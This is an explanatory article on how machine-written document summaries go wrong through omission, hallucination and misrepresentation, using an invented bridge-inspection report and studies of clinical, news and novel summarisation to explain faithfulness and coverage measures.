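# Errors in automated document summaries: omission, hallucination and misrepresentation, and why readers miss them

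## Sources, summaries and what a reader depends on

Automatic summarisation uses a computer program to shorten a document while keeping its most important information. Researchers have worked on such programs since the 1950s. Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2024), in *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization*, divide that history into four stages. Early programs selected sentences using statistics such as word counts. In the 2010s, neural networks learned from pairs of documents and summaries. Later networks learned from large amounts of general text before being trained to summarise. Since GPT-3, large language models have largely taken over, and they can summarise almost any text on request without special training. People now use them to summarise contracts, medical records and meeting transcripts, and often read only the summary.

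The source is the document, record or transcript that a program summarizes. A summary can fail by leaving out something the reader needed (omission), making a claim that the source does not support (hallucination), or using source material misleadingly (misrepresentation). How much harm an error does depends partly on how the program produced the summary and partly on what the reader does with it.

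Take an invented case. A council receives an inspector's report on its bridges. The report contains ten claims, a claim being the smallest statement that someone could check by itself:

1. The inspector examined four bridges.
2. Three of them need no work.
3. The fourth, Mill Lane bridge, has corroded bearings (the parts that pass the weight of the deck to the supports).
4. Mill Lane bridge may stay open.
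5. It may stay open only to vehicles under 18 tonnes.
6. It may stay open only if the council re-inspects it by 1 March.
7. The inspector could not reach its north support.
8. A blocked drain may be the cause of the corrosion.
9. The council's engineer would close the bridge.
10. Repairs would cost £240,000.

### Copied sentences and new ones

An extractive summary consists of sentences copied from the source. The program labels each source sentence 1 (keep) or 0 (drop) and prints the sentences labeled 1. For an abstractive summary, the program writes new sentences.

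Zhang and colleagues show an extractive and an abstractive summary of one news article, about high-wire performer Nik Wallenda's plan to walk on top of a moving observation wheel in Orlando. The extractive version is three of the reporter's own sentences. It never gives Wallenda's first name because it leaves out the sentences with his full name. It refers to him only as "the 36-year-old daredevil", a "seventh-generation member" of the Flying Wallenda family and "he". The abstractive version reads much better. It opens with his full name and covers his earlier walks over the Grand Canyon, over Niagara Falls and between Chicago skyscrapers in a single clause.

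The survey describes extractive summaries as inherently faithful, if sometimes repetitive or disjointed, and abstractive ones as vulnerable to hallucination. "Inherently faithful" is a little generous, because a program that copied claim 4 about Mill Lane and dropped claim 5 would alter nothing but could still mislead the driver of a 30-tonne lorry. Copying does rule out one large class of error, since it cannot introduce an invented figure.

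Large language models normally write the abstractive kind, and they do it one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model, a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, takes in the source and the instruction as one long sequence of tokens and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. If *x* is the source and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the tokens of the summary, each step draws on

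p(*yₜ* | *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁, *x*),

the probability of the next token given the source and everything in the summary so far.

Suppose the model has produced "Mill Lane bridge may stay open". Grammatically, either a full stop or "only" could come next. The source should make "only" more likely, and often it does. But nothing checks the finished sentence against the source unless somebody adds a step to do so.

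Training does not fully make up for that. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MMLDSum-LLM*, set out the usual training objective, which is to minimise

−Σ log p(*yₜ*\* | *y*₁\* … *yₜ*₋₁\*, *x*),

where *y*\* is a reference summary, that is, a model answer. The sum falls as the network gives each reference token a higher probability, and every token counts the same. The word "only" weighs no more than "the". When these researchers gave extra weight to tokens that matched key terms, a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, went from recovering 46% of the reference summaries' claims to recovering 51%. That is a modest gain, but it suggests that equal weighting is part of the problem. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had made a related complaint: training for likelihood does not necessarily reward a model for sticking to the document.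 Commercial models also go through later rounds of training that reward whole answers, so the objective above is only part of their history.

A model can draw on what it learned in training as well as on the source. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 summarise the plots of 25 classics, first from title and author alone and then from the full text, with an instruction to use no prior knowledge. Each model wrote five summaries of each kind per book, and both models then judged all 25 pairings for completeness. On average, they preferred the summaries written from the full text. For *Ulysses*, *Hamlet*, *The Divine Comedy* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, though, at least some combinations of writer and judge favoured the summaries from memory. The judges rated completeness and not accuracy, so the experiment does not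 show which summaries had more errors. Still, a good summary of a famous book is poor evidence that the model used the copy it received. The Mill Lane report is not in any model's training data, so a model that misses something in the text can only fill the gap from what bridge reports are usually like.

### When the source is too long

So far the model has had the whole source, but often it does not. A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, and this limit is called its context window. Early models could process a few thousand tokens. The two in the book experiment can process a million, enough for all of *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which is roughly 600,000. But the product built around a model may give it much less text than the window can hold, and products have three common ways of handling the excess.

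One way to handle a long document is to cut it. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, as it stood in June 2026, the product puts the first 110,000 tokens of a long document in the context window and the rest only in a search index. OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* lists a limit of two million tokens per text file. If the Enterprise limit applied to a file of that size, the model would start with 5.5% of it in the context window.

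The search index is meant to supply the rest. The model turns the user's request into a search phrase, and the software fetches passages that match. This works well for a question such as "What is the weight limit on Mill Lane bridge?" but badly for "Summarise this report", because that request contains nothing to match. OpenAI acknowledges that the approach can perform poorly on summaries of very large documents. One workaround, which *BookAsSumQA* (2025) applies to novels, is to search for one aspect of the text at a time and summarise the results. Somebody has to think of the aspect beforehand, though, and few people would think of "parts of the bridge the inspector could not reach".

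The remaining option is to split the source into chunks, and *BooookScore* (2023) compared two ways of doing it. In hierarchical merging, the model summarises each chunk separately and then summarises the summaries, in several layers if needed. In incremental updating, it keeps one running summary and revises it after each chunk. Merging gave more coherent summaries but could lose detail. *CourtPressGER* (2025), a project that turns German court rulings into press releases, used merging for models whose context windows could not hold a ruling. In the bridge example, if claim 4 falls at the end of one chunk and claims 5 and 6 at the start of the next, the model reads the permission separately from its conditions. Anything left out of the first layer is lost, because later layers work only from summaries. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*,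 found that both methods made summaries less faithful to their sources.

Fitting the whole input into the context window does not guarantee a faithful summary either. The same researchers used an automatic checker on summaries from six document collections and found that models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 tended to summarise the beginning and end of the input more faithfully than the middle. *ARC* (2025) found the same pattern in long legal cases, where arguments near the beginning and end were more likely to reach the summary, although the reference summaries did not favour those positions. Those models are now old, but the weakness has not obviously gone away. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 recovered 90% of the reference claims on their collection of long illustrated documents, far ahead of most rivals, but even its performance declined at 64,000 tokens.

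Users may not know which of these things has happened to their document. In *How reference and document lengths affect Copilot responses*, last updated in April 2026, Microsoft warns that its assistant Copilot sometimes uses only the beginning of a document and may give less attention to the middle of a long file. It advises people to summarise long reports in parts. Yet Microsoft's product roadmap (2025) lists Copilot in Word as able to summarise about 1.5 million words. Perhaps different features have different limits. One Word user, Dennis (2026), complained on a Microsoft forum that Copilot had stopped reading the whole of a document and gave no notice of it. This is a single complaint, and the explanation of the cause came from Copilot itself, so it is weak evidence of what went wrong. Dennis noticed the problem only because the response looked wrong to someone who knew the document.

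### Deciding whether to read, and not reading

Unlike Dennis, many people who ask for a summary do not know the document. Whether that matters depends on what they want the summary for.

Librarians and publishers decided decades ago what readers should be able to use abstracts for, the short accounts that precede scientific papers. ISO's *Documentation* (1976), the international standard for abstracts, lists two main uses. An abstract lets readers decide whether they need the whole document, and it lets some readers skip the document. ISO reviewed the standard in 2020 and kept it in force. The American equivalent, NISO's *Guidelines for Abstracts* (1997), lists the same two uses and includes a reminder to authors that many people will read only the title and abstract.

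Both standards let readers skip the document only if it is of fringe or marginal interest to them, a condition that is easy to miss. A civil engineer in another county could reasonably learn about Mill Lane from an abstract and move on. The councillor who has to decide whether lorries may cross on Monday has more than a marginal interest, and summaries increasingly go to people in that position.

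When someone uses a summary to decide whether to read the source, they soon discover many of the summary's errors. If it wrongly suggests that the report is about closing all four bridges, the councillor opens the report and finds out. But if the summary makes the report look routine, the councillor never opens it, and the error stands. When someone uses the summary in place of the source, nothing later corrects its errors. Everything the councillor believes about the report comes from the summary, including any belief about what the report leaves unsaid. Acting on a summary without consulting the source for the point in question is called reliance. It means trusting that someone or something else has made the right selection, and the summary itself gives little help in judging whether that trust is deserved.

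The standards distinguish an indicative abstract, which describes what a document covers, from an informative one, which reports what the document found. "Covers the condition of four road bridges, with restrictions and costs" is indicative, and it gives too little information to manage a road network. Machine summaries are usually informative, which makes it tempting to read no further. For this reason or a similar one, ISO asks more of informative abstracts. Their writers should separate conjecture from fact and indicate limits of reliability and ranges of validity. To meet these requirements, an abstract of the bridge report would have to keep the 18-tonne limit, the fact that the north support was not seen, and the "may" in the claim about the drain.

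### Faithful and true

A summary is faithful to the degree that its source supports its claims, even if those claims are false. Suppose an inspector mistakes old paint for rust and reports that sound bearings are corroded. A summary that repeats this claim is fully faithful to the report, but it is false because of the inspector's mistake.

The opposite case, in which a summary adds a true fact that its source doesn't contain, causes more argument. Maynez and colleagues describe a BBC article about the race for London mayor that never mentions the year. One system's summary placed the election in 2016, which was correct but unfaithful to the article. People also add such facts. The reference summary of the Wallenda article correctly dates the death of Wallenda's great-grandfather to 1978, although the article as printed in the survey contains no such date.

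Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus among researchers on whether a summary should be allowed to add true information that is not in its source. They favoured allowing such additions when they make the summary better. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, also saw value in them as background. The abstracting standards forbid them. Inconsistent terms make the disagreement harder to follow. According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), researchers use "faithfulness", "factual consistency" and "factual errors" for much the same phenomenon.

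The standards have the stronger case when the reader will not open the source, because that reader wants to know what the inspector found. If a summary correctly adds that a school bus route runs along Mill Lane, the councillor will naturally assume that the inspector considered the buses when allowing the bridge to stay open. That assumption may be false.

### Two fractions

Faithfulness and coverage both come down to counting claims:

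**Faithfulness** = summary claims that the source supports ÷ all claims in the summary

**Coverage** = source claims that the summary keeps ÷ all claims in the source

Published measures differ in what they count. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) scores faithfulness by the sentence and replaces coverage with completeness, the share of "keyfacts" that the summary retains. In its worked example, one of three summary sentences is correct, so faithfulness is 33%, and three of four keyfacts survive, so completeness is 75%. *UniSumEval* (2024) defines both in the same way. Scoring by the sentence is coarser, since one wrong word makes the whole sentence count as incorrect. Scoring by keyfacts requires someone to decide which facts are key, and Song and colleagues think people do this best because they know the priorities of their field. The two scores measure different things, and *Learning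 to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) states that a completeness score does not directly assess whether a summary is faithful.

Now suppose the councillor receives this:

> The inspector examined four bridges. Three need no work. Mill Lane bridge has corroded bearings but may stay open. Repairs would cost £240,000.

The summary contains claims 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. All five are in the report, so faithfulness is 5/5. (A strict checker might object that the report never allows the bridge to stay open *without conditions*, but the score counts each claim separately, and claim 4 is in the report.) The report makes ten claims, so coverage is 5/10. The summary omits the weight limit, the deadline for re-inspection, the support nobody examined, the possible cause and the engineer who would close the bridge. Its faithfulness score is perfect even though it leaves out every condition and warning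 about the open bridge.

A coverage score of 5/10 is not in itself a cause for alarm, because a summary that kept every claim in the report would have little point. The score also doesn't depend on which half of the claims is kept. A summary made of claims 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9 would also score 5/5 and 5/10, and the councillor would learn from it that Mill Lane has corroded bearings, that it may stay open only to vehicles under 18 tonnes and only with a re-inspection by 1 March, and that the council's engineer would close it anyway.

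## Hallucination: claims the source does not support

Both versions of the councillor's summary had perfect faithfulness scores. Now add two sentences to the first one:

> The council must complete the repairs by 30 June. The weight limit on Mill Lane bridge is 80 tonnes.

The inspector's report supports neither the repair deadline nor the 80-tonne limit, so both are hallucinations and the score falls from 5/5 to 5/7. The deadline is a fabrication, a hallucination that adds something not in the source. The report gives a cost for the repairs and a date for re-inspection, but no deadline for finishing them. The 80-tonne limit is a contradiction, a hallucination that conflicts with the source. The limit in the report is 18 tonnes.

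The two kinds of hallucination differ in whether the claim and the source could both be true. The council might well have a deadline of 30 June that the inspector did not mention, but the limit cannot be both 18 tonnes and 80 tonnes.

These two errors also take different amounts of work to expose. The councillor can disprove the 80-tonne limit by finding the line that gives the real figure, but would have to read the whole report to be sure that it gives no repair deadline.

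### Hard cases

The school bus route counts as a fabrication under this definition because it appears nowhere in the report, even though it really does run along Mill Lane. Some researchers label such true additions separately. In summaries of BBC articles, Cao and colleagues labelled names and other entities that were missing from the article as "factual" or "non-factual" hallucinations. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of 750 summaries by ten language models in which people marked the errors, calls an addition "benign" if general knowledge supports it and "unwanted" if nothing does.

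How much this matters depends on how often the additions are true. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues let annotators use Wikipedia and Google to check hallucinated summaries, and found that more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations (their term for material from outside the article) were wrong. Current models have learned from far more text, so their additions are probably true more often, but the councillor still can't tell which ones are.

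Inferences are harder to classify. Maynez and colleagues do not count a statement as a hallucination if a reader could infer it from the document, and this seems right. "A 30-tonne lorry may not use Mill Lane bridge" is not in the report, but it follows from the 18-tonne limit. "The £240,000 is for Mill Lane bridge" is nearly as safe, since the other three need no work. "The inspector considers the bridge safe for cars" is less clear. The inspector let cars use it, but only if the council re-inspects it, and had not seen one of the supports. Some people would accept the sentence and others would call it a fabrication. *FaithBench* has a third label, "questionable", for such cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its annotators scored 0.748 on the clear cases and 0.58 when "questionable" counted as a separate category.

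Background knowledge causes a similar problem. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of President without connecting the two. A journalist who writes "President Obama" in a summary of it has hallucinated, by their definition. This is harsh, since the phrase is harmless, but relaxing the definition would require someone to decide what every reader knows, and a bridge engineer and a councillor know different things.

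### From two kinds of error to many

Most early researchers only asked whether a summary was right or wrong. In May 2020, Maynez and colleagues divided hallucinations into two types by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses information in the document, and an extrinsic one adds information from elsewhere. Later papers often define the terms a little differently. For example, *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a paper on medical notes, describes intrinsic errors as those that contradict the source.

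Those definitions usually agree, but not always. In the 2020 study, one system described Sadiq Khan as a "former London mayor". Maynez and colleagues classed this as intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the mayoralty. But they say only that the article does not confirm the claim, which makes it a fabrication rather than a contradiction. The definitions would also disagree if the councillor's summary said that the council must complete the repairs by 1 March, which the report gives as the date for the re-inspection. Counts of "intrinsic" errors from different papers are therefore not strictly comparable.

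In *Truth or Error*, Lux, Sappelli and Larson (2020) separated how an error arises from how it affects the reader. They printed 393 machine-written sentences on cards, each with its news article, and six people at a news company sorted the cards into piles. The resulting typology has two dimensions. The first describes what the program did with the words. It might drop necessary words from a sentence, wrongly combine words from several sentences, introduce new words, or leave in a word such as "he" after cutting the name it referred to. The second describes the resulting sentence, which may be malformed or misleading. Readers stumble over a malformed sentence. A misleading one may say something the article does not entail (roughly, a fabrication), contradict the article, or imply something the article did not, which is closer to misrepresentation.

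The three researchers then applied their typology to four systems' summaries of 30 articles. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.44 for meaning and 0.46 for wording, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed mostly about whether a sentence contained an error at all, and seldom about which kind it was.

Some of this was oversight. Fourteen misleading sentences were each missed by at least one of the three annotators. One article reported that a spokesman for Kindercare, "a nationally-acclaimed education, care and resource provider", had confirmed that an employee called Schwab was on leave. The summary applied that description to Schwab. Two annotators missed the mistake, although they had written the typology and were looking for errors.

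In another 20 cases, one annotator found a sentence misleading and the other two accepted it. For example, a football article said that a team at the bottom of the table was fighting for "Premier League survival", which the summary shortened to "survival". Two annotators knew that this meant avoiding relegation. The third flagged the sentence, which could suggest that the club might cease to exist. *FEQA* (2020) found a similar problem with other annotators, who agreed less about faithfulness when summaries reworded their sources more.

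Later schemes were more numerous and more detailed. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* pooled the error labels from nine datasets, and *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries* (2024) notes how many different schemes the datasets used. One refinement divides intrinsic errors by whether the mistake is in a person or number, the relation between two things, or the whole sentence. This can help a developer find where a system fails, but it doesn't resolve disagreement over whether there is an error at all.

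### Why models write unsupported claims

One cause is the training data. A model trained to reproduce reference summaries learns their faults too. In the BBC collection that Maynez and colleagues used, the reference for each article is its own introductory sentence, where journalists often put facts that the rest of the article does not repeat. Annotators found hallucinations in 76.9% of a sample of 500 references, and in between 73.1% and 79.3% of the summaries from each of the four systems trained on the collection. *FEQA* reports that unsupported additions were more common from systems trained on these BBC articles, while conflicts with the source were more common from systems trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles.

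Bad references cannot be the whole explanation, because only 7.4% of the BBC references contained an intrinsic hallucination, compared with 16.9% to 19.9% of the systems' summaries. Today's large language models also learn from far more than one collection of news articles, so bad references probably matter less than they did in 2020.

Another cause is that documents of the same type tend to have the same parts. Inspection reports often include a deadline for repairs, and hospital notes often include a follow-up date. If a document lacks one of these parts, a model may still give a high probability to words that would supply it.

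Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence of this in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*. They took doctors' notes from 100 randomly chosen visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, and told GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to summarise each note and include nothing that was not in it. The study was published in June 2025 but used versions of the models from June 2023.

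Emergency doctors in training compared each summary with its note and recorded three kinds of error. An "inaccuracy" (in effect, a contradiction) was false or conflicted with the note, a "hallucination" (a fabrication) was absent from the note, and an "omission" was relevant information that the summary left out. Among GPT-4's summaries, 42% had at least one fabrication, 10% a contradiction and 47% an omission, while a third had no errors. GPT-3.5 did worse on all three kinds of error, at 64%, 36% and 50%.

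The reviewers' comments describe 48 fabrications by GPT-4. In 15 of them, the model invented text to replace what the hospital had removed to protect patients' privacy. One summary included "headache" where the note had a gap. Another filled a gap with a diagnosis of vertigo, likely due to a stroke, for a patient who had a migraine. The doctor who rated the errors for potential harm gave that one 6 on a scale from 0 to 7.

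Another 27 concerned what should happen after the visit. GPT-4 referred to specialist appointments that nobody had arranged, instructions to keep taking medicines, and warnings about when to return. Williams and colleagues observe that this advice was often appropriate, as if drawn from the standard precautions for the patient's diagnosis. One would expect such advice from a model that fills in the usual slots of a summary.

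The removed text was an artefact of the study, since a hospital summarising its own records would not have to redact them first. When the researchers excluded the fabrications about removed text and follow-up advice, the share of error-free summaries by GPT-4 rose from 33% to 47%. The invented follow-up advice is harder to excuse, even if it was sensible, because a family doctor who reads that the hospital warned a patient about fever will assume that it did.

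GPT-4's contradictions were few but had more potential for harm on average than its fabrications (0.70 against 0.42), though both averages were low. One summary called a patient a former smoker when the note described a former drinker who had never smoked. Two got examination findings wrong, and one of these gave a positive result for an eye-movement test that helps doctors recognise a stroke, when the actual result was negative.

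Fabrications made up an even larger share of errors in an August 2025 study of novel-length texts, *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the full text of 16 novels averaging about 100,000 tokens. The models wrote summaries in answer to questions about particular passages, and GPT-4o acted as an LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare a summary with its source and report errors. It classed 95% of the errors as extrinsic. Most of the novels were published in or around January 2025, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have been recalling them. More likely, they were writing what tends to happen in similar novels.

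The 95% is probably too high. The judge compared each sentence with the 4,000-token passage that the question was about, not with the whole novel, so a true detail from another chapter could look like an invention. Human experts checked the judge's verdicts on whether sentences had support, and it scored 91.6% against theirs, but they did not check how it sorted the errors into kinds.

Sometimes the source contains the right information and the model still writes something else. In the bridge report, the council's engineer would close a bridge that the inspector would leave open. If engineers and inspectors agree in most reports, "the council's engineer agrees" could be the more likely continuation. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes how an imbalance in training data can make a false continuation more probable than the correct one, especially when the correct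 fact is rare. *FaithBench* includes a case in which a model "corrected" a passage from its own knowledge. This can be a problem even when the source is wrong, because someone who wants a summary of a witness statement needs to know what the witness said, including any mistakes.

Shortening can also produce a falsehood, as it did with Schwab. In a much better-known case, from December 2024, a new iPhone feature that condensed several alerts from one app into a single notification displayed the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" under the BBC's name. Mangione, who was in custody charged with murdering Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself. The BBC had published no such story and complained to Apple, which suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025.

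The news involved a suspect, a shooting and a victim, but the notification had room for only a few words about it and left out Thompson's name. "Shoots" normally needs an object, and the software may have added "himself" because it is a common one. This is a guess, though it fits the result. As an account of the shooting that the BBC had covered, the notification contradicted the source, because it put the suspect in the victim's place. Many people would have read it as news of a second shooting, which would make it a fabrication. Either way, a summary with room for Thompson's name would have been less likely to go wrong.

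### Old rates and new ones

Models have improved since these studies, but it is hard to say by how much because the tests keep changing. *FaithBench* took its articles from a hallucination leaderboard run by the company Vectara. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), these were the articles on which automatic detectors disagreed most, so the error rates are for difficult cases. Vectara has since introduced a harder set of unpublished articles to test models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A new model could be a better summariser than an old one and still score worse on the new articles than the old model did on the old ones.

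The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates from another leaderboard, which uses an LLM judge guided by examples of human-marked errors. Among the models shown, the rates range from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B.

OpenAI's late-2026 hallucination figures for GPT-6 Astra changed on the day of the launch. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), archived copies of the launch post listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% early in the afternoon and 2% by 5:20 p.m. The rate listed for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the models' performance, and it kept changing the hallucination figure afterwards.

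| Model | Test | Published | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTS2S | One-sentence summaries of BBC articles (Maynez and colleagues) | May 2020 | 73.1% of summaries with a hallucination |
| GPT-4 | Summaries of emergency notes (Williams and colleagues) | June 2025 | 42% of summaries with a fabrication, 10% with a contradiction |
| GPT-4o | Summaries of passages in novels (Deng and colleagues) | August 2025 | 36% to 39% of sentences unsupported |
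| GPT-4o | FaithJudge leaderboard | 2025 | 15.85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's launch figures, as revised that day (Fortune) | September 2026 | 9.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's launch figures, as revised that day (Fortune) | September 2026 | 2% |

The rates in the last column come from different tests, so the drop from 73.1% to 2% is not a record of progress. GPT-4o appears twice, in slightly different versions, and its rate on novels is more than double its rate on the leaderboard. Comparisons within one test are safer. On OpenAI's test, Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's before the revision and about a fifth after it, so Astra hallucinated much less on either count. But 2% on that test does not mean that a summary of the bridge report has a 2% chance of containing an invented deadline. Estimating that chance would require testing Astra on inspection reports.

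## Omission: when leaving something out is an error

The councillor's first summary left out the 18-tonne limit, which made it unsafe even before the false deadline and the false weight limit were added. It also left out the blocked drain, but that hardly matters for a decision about lorries.

Every summary leaves things out. An absence is an error, an omission, when three conditions hold:

1. The source contains the fact.
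2. The reader needs the fact for the purpose at hand.
3. The reader would wrongly take its absence as a sign that there is nothing to know.

If the inspector never looked at the parapets, a summary that doesn't mention them has omitted nothing. Any fault lies in the inspection. But the inspector did record being unable to reach the north support, so a summary that leaves this out has omitted a fact in the source.

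Readers may need a fact that they would not think to ask for. Few councillors would ask whether the inspector saw all the supports, but the answer affects whether they should trust the permission to keep the bridge open.

The third condition depends on what the reader already knows. A bridge engineer who reads about corroded bearings expects a weight limit, and would look for one if the summary gave none. The councillor would take "may stay open" to mean open to everyone. Adding "subject to conditions in the report" to the summary could prevent that mistake without giving the limit. This would be less useful than the figure, but the councillor would know there was something to look up.

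Researchers seldom test the third condition because they would have to study readers as well as texts. Williams and colleagues found omissions in 47% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency notes, but they counted missing relevant information whether or not a reader would have noticed. Most of the figures below count omissions in a similar way.

### Same coverage, different harm

Two more summaries of the bridge report each keep nine of the ten claims, a coverage of 9/10. One drops the repair cost of £240,000 and the other drops the 18-tonne limit. For the councillor deciding about Monday's lorries, only the second omission is dangerous.

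A score can reflect the difference if each claim has a weight:

**Weighted coverage** = total weight of the claims the summary keeps ÷ total weight of all claims in the source

Suppose a claim gets a weight of 3 if it could change the reader's decision, 1 if it helps explain the situation and 0 otherwise. For the councillor, three claims get 3: the bridge may stay open, the limit is 18 tonnes, and the council's engineer would close it. The corroded bearings, the re-inspection date and the unseen support get 1 each, and the other four claims get 0. The weights add up to 12.

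Now suppose the council's treasurer reads the same report to prepare a repair budget. The treasurer gives 3 to the cost, to the three bridges that need no work, and to the north support, which might need expensive repairs. The weight limit and the number of bridges get 0, and the remaining five claims get 1, for a total of 14.

| Summary | Coverage | Weighted for the councillor | Weighted for the treasurer |
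|---|---|---|---|
| Without the repair cost | 9/10 | 12/12 | 11/14 |
| Without the 18-tonne limit | 9/10 | 9/12 | 14/14 |

Whether a missing claim counts as an omission depends on who is reading the summary and why, so the same summary can work for one reader and be faulty for another.

Weighting is also flawed, because it scores each claim separately. Suppose the summary without the weight limit also left out the claim that the bridge may stay open. Its score for the councillor would fall from 9/12 to 6/12, but it would probably be safer than the version that includes the permission without the limit. A councillor who read about corroded bearings but found nothing on whether the bridge was open would have to ask.

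Real products often use the same instructions for readers with different purposes. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, studied a tool that summarises patients' records at UC San Diego Health. Epic, a company that sells record software to hospitals, built it on GPT-4 and gave it a single fixed prompt. Six emergency doctors and four primary care doctors tried it in August and September 2024 and commented on 147 summaries. One doctor complained that a summary left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, and another that a summary for a patient having a colonoscopy listed bunions and chicken pox.

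Kahl and colleagues think that using one prompt for both specialties probably caused some of the omissions, since the specialties look for different things in a record. This is plausible, but they did not test separate prompts.

### Facts the model never received

The note about the transplant assessment was among those summarised, so the model omitted a fact that was in its input. Other facts never reached the model, because the San Diego tool could handle only 8,192 tokens, including its own output. Twenty-seven comments concerned limits of this kind, and one doctor wrote that the limit had restricted a summary to two notes.

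A better prompt might have kept the transplant assessment in the summary, but no prompt can recover a note that the software left out. Missing notes can also make a coverage score misleading. A summary could keep every important claim in two notes and score perfectly against them while missing most of the patient's history. If the reader believes the summary covers the whole record, evaluators need to measure omissions against the whole record.

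Newer models accept far more text, but the products built on them may not supply it. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated another Epic tool, IP Insights, in a seven-hospital health system. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), they examined 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters and found that the tool used a mean of 5.8% of the available notes.

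The 5.8% is a share of the notes, and hospital notes repeat each other a great deal, so a well-chosen 5.8% could contain much more than 5.8% of what a doctor needs. But if a patient's allergy appears only in a note outside the selection, no model can include it in the summary based on the notes it was given.

The researchers also looked for hallucinations, using an automatic detector they built to divide summaries into claims and check them. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims in 671 summaries, or about seven of the 60 claims in an average summary. In a validation test, the detector had agreed with physicians on 96.95% of claims, but the test used only 295 claims from five summaries.

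When the tool produced two summaries for the same request, they often differed. Of 385 such pairs, 32.7% had identical wording and 37.9% had the same meaning. In the other 62.1%, what a doctor learned about the patient could depend on which version the tool produced. Perhaps for this reason, only 45.9% of the clinicians surveyed felt comfortable relying on the output with little verification, although 97.8% found the tool easy to use.

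### How common omissions are

In San Diego, 46 comments mentioned missing information and five mentioned hallucinations or other mistakes. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), a synopsis of a study of 384 hospital discharges, also names missing details as the main concern. But comments are not a count of errors, and nobody asked the ten San Diego doctors to go through every record and list what was missing.

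Audits of AI scribes come closer to a count. A scribe takes in a medical consultation, usually by listening, and drafts the doctor's note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. The consultations included recordings with actors as patients, simulated American appointments, and scenarios the researchers wrote. One product wrote two notes per consultation, and the census covers 565 notes in total, most of them from August 2026 and the rest from June.

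Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of those 5,898, and a third model settled their disagreements. This left 618 verified findings, many of them duplicates, in 177 notes. By this count, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one verified failure.

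Some of the failures are omissions. In one consultation, a doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note gave the resulting advice without the diagnosis. In another, the patient answered the doctor's question about allergies, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. A third note left out the instruction to stay off work. Only one of the three products left out diagnoses, and it did so in both of its note formats, so the omissions probably reflect how that product lays out its notes.

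Omissions made up 23.1% of the verified findings, far below the share in earlier audits. Fox and colleagues cite Biro and colleagues (2025), who found that omissions were 83% of one scribe's errors and 54% of another's. Anderson and colleagues (2025) found 76.3% across five scribes, and Kernberg and colleagues (2024) found 86.3% when GPT-4 wrote notes from transcripts.

This may be because the newer products omit less, or because the census used a different standard. Its reviewing models were instructed to reject a finding if they had any defensible reason to. A wrong dose is hard to defend, but a reviewer can nearly always argue that a missing fact was not important enough to include. The panel upheld 24.6% of the proposed fabrications and only 6.1% of the proposed omissions.

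To measure the effect of those orders, Fox and colleagues had the stricter of the two models review 1,295 of the proposed errors, from 115 notes, again. This time they told it to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The model upheld 79.0% of the proposed errors, up from 9.3%. Under this lenient instruction, 97% of notes had at least one failure, compared with 28% under the full panel.

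The strict percentage is probably too low, though neither percentage is the true error rate. Two clinicians separately reviewed samples without knowing what the panel had decided. They upheld 32 of 33 verified findings, but also judged all 13 of the rejected findings they saw to be genuine errors. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may tend to accept whatever errors they are asked to check. The researchers have a commercial interest in the subject because they work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI output, though none of the scribes is theirs.

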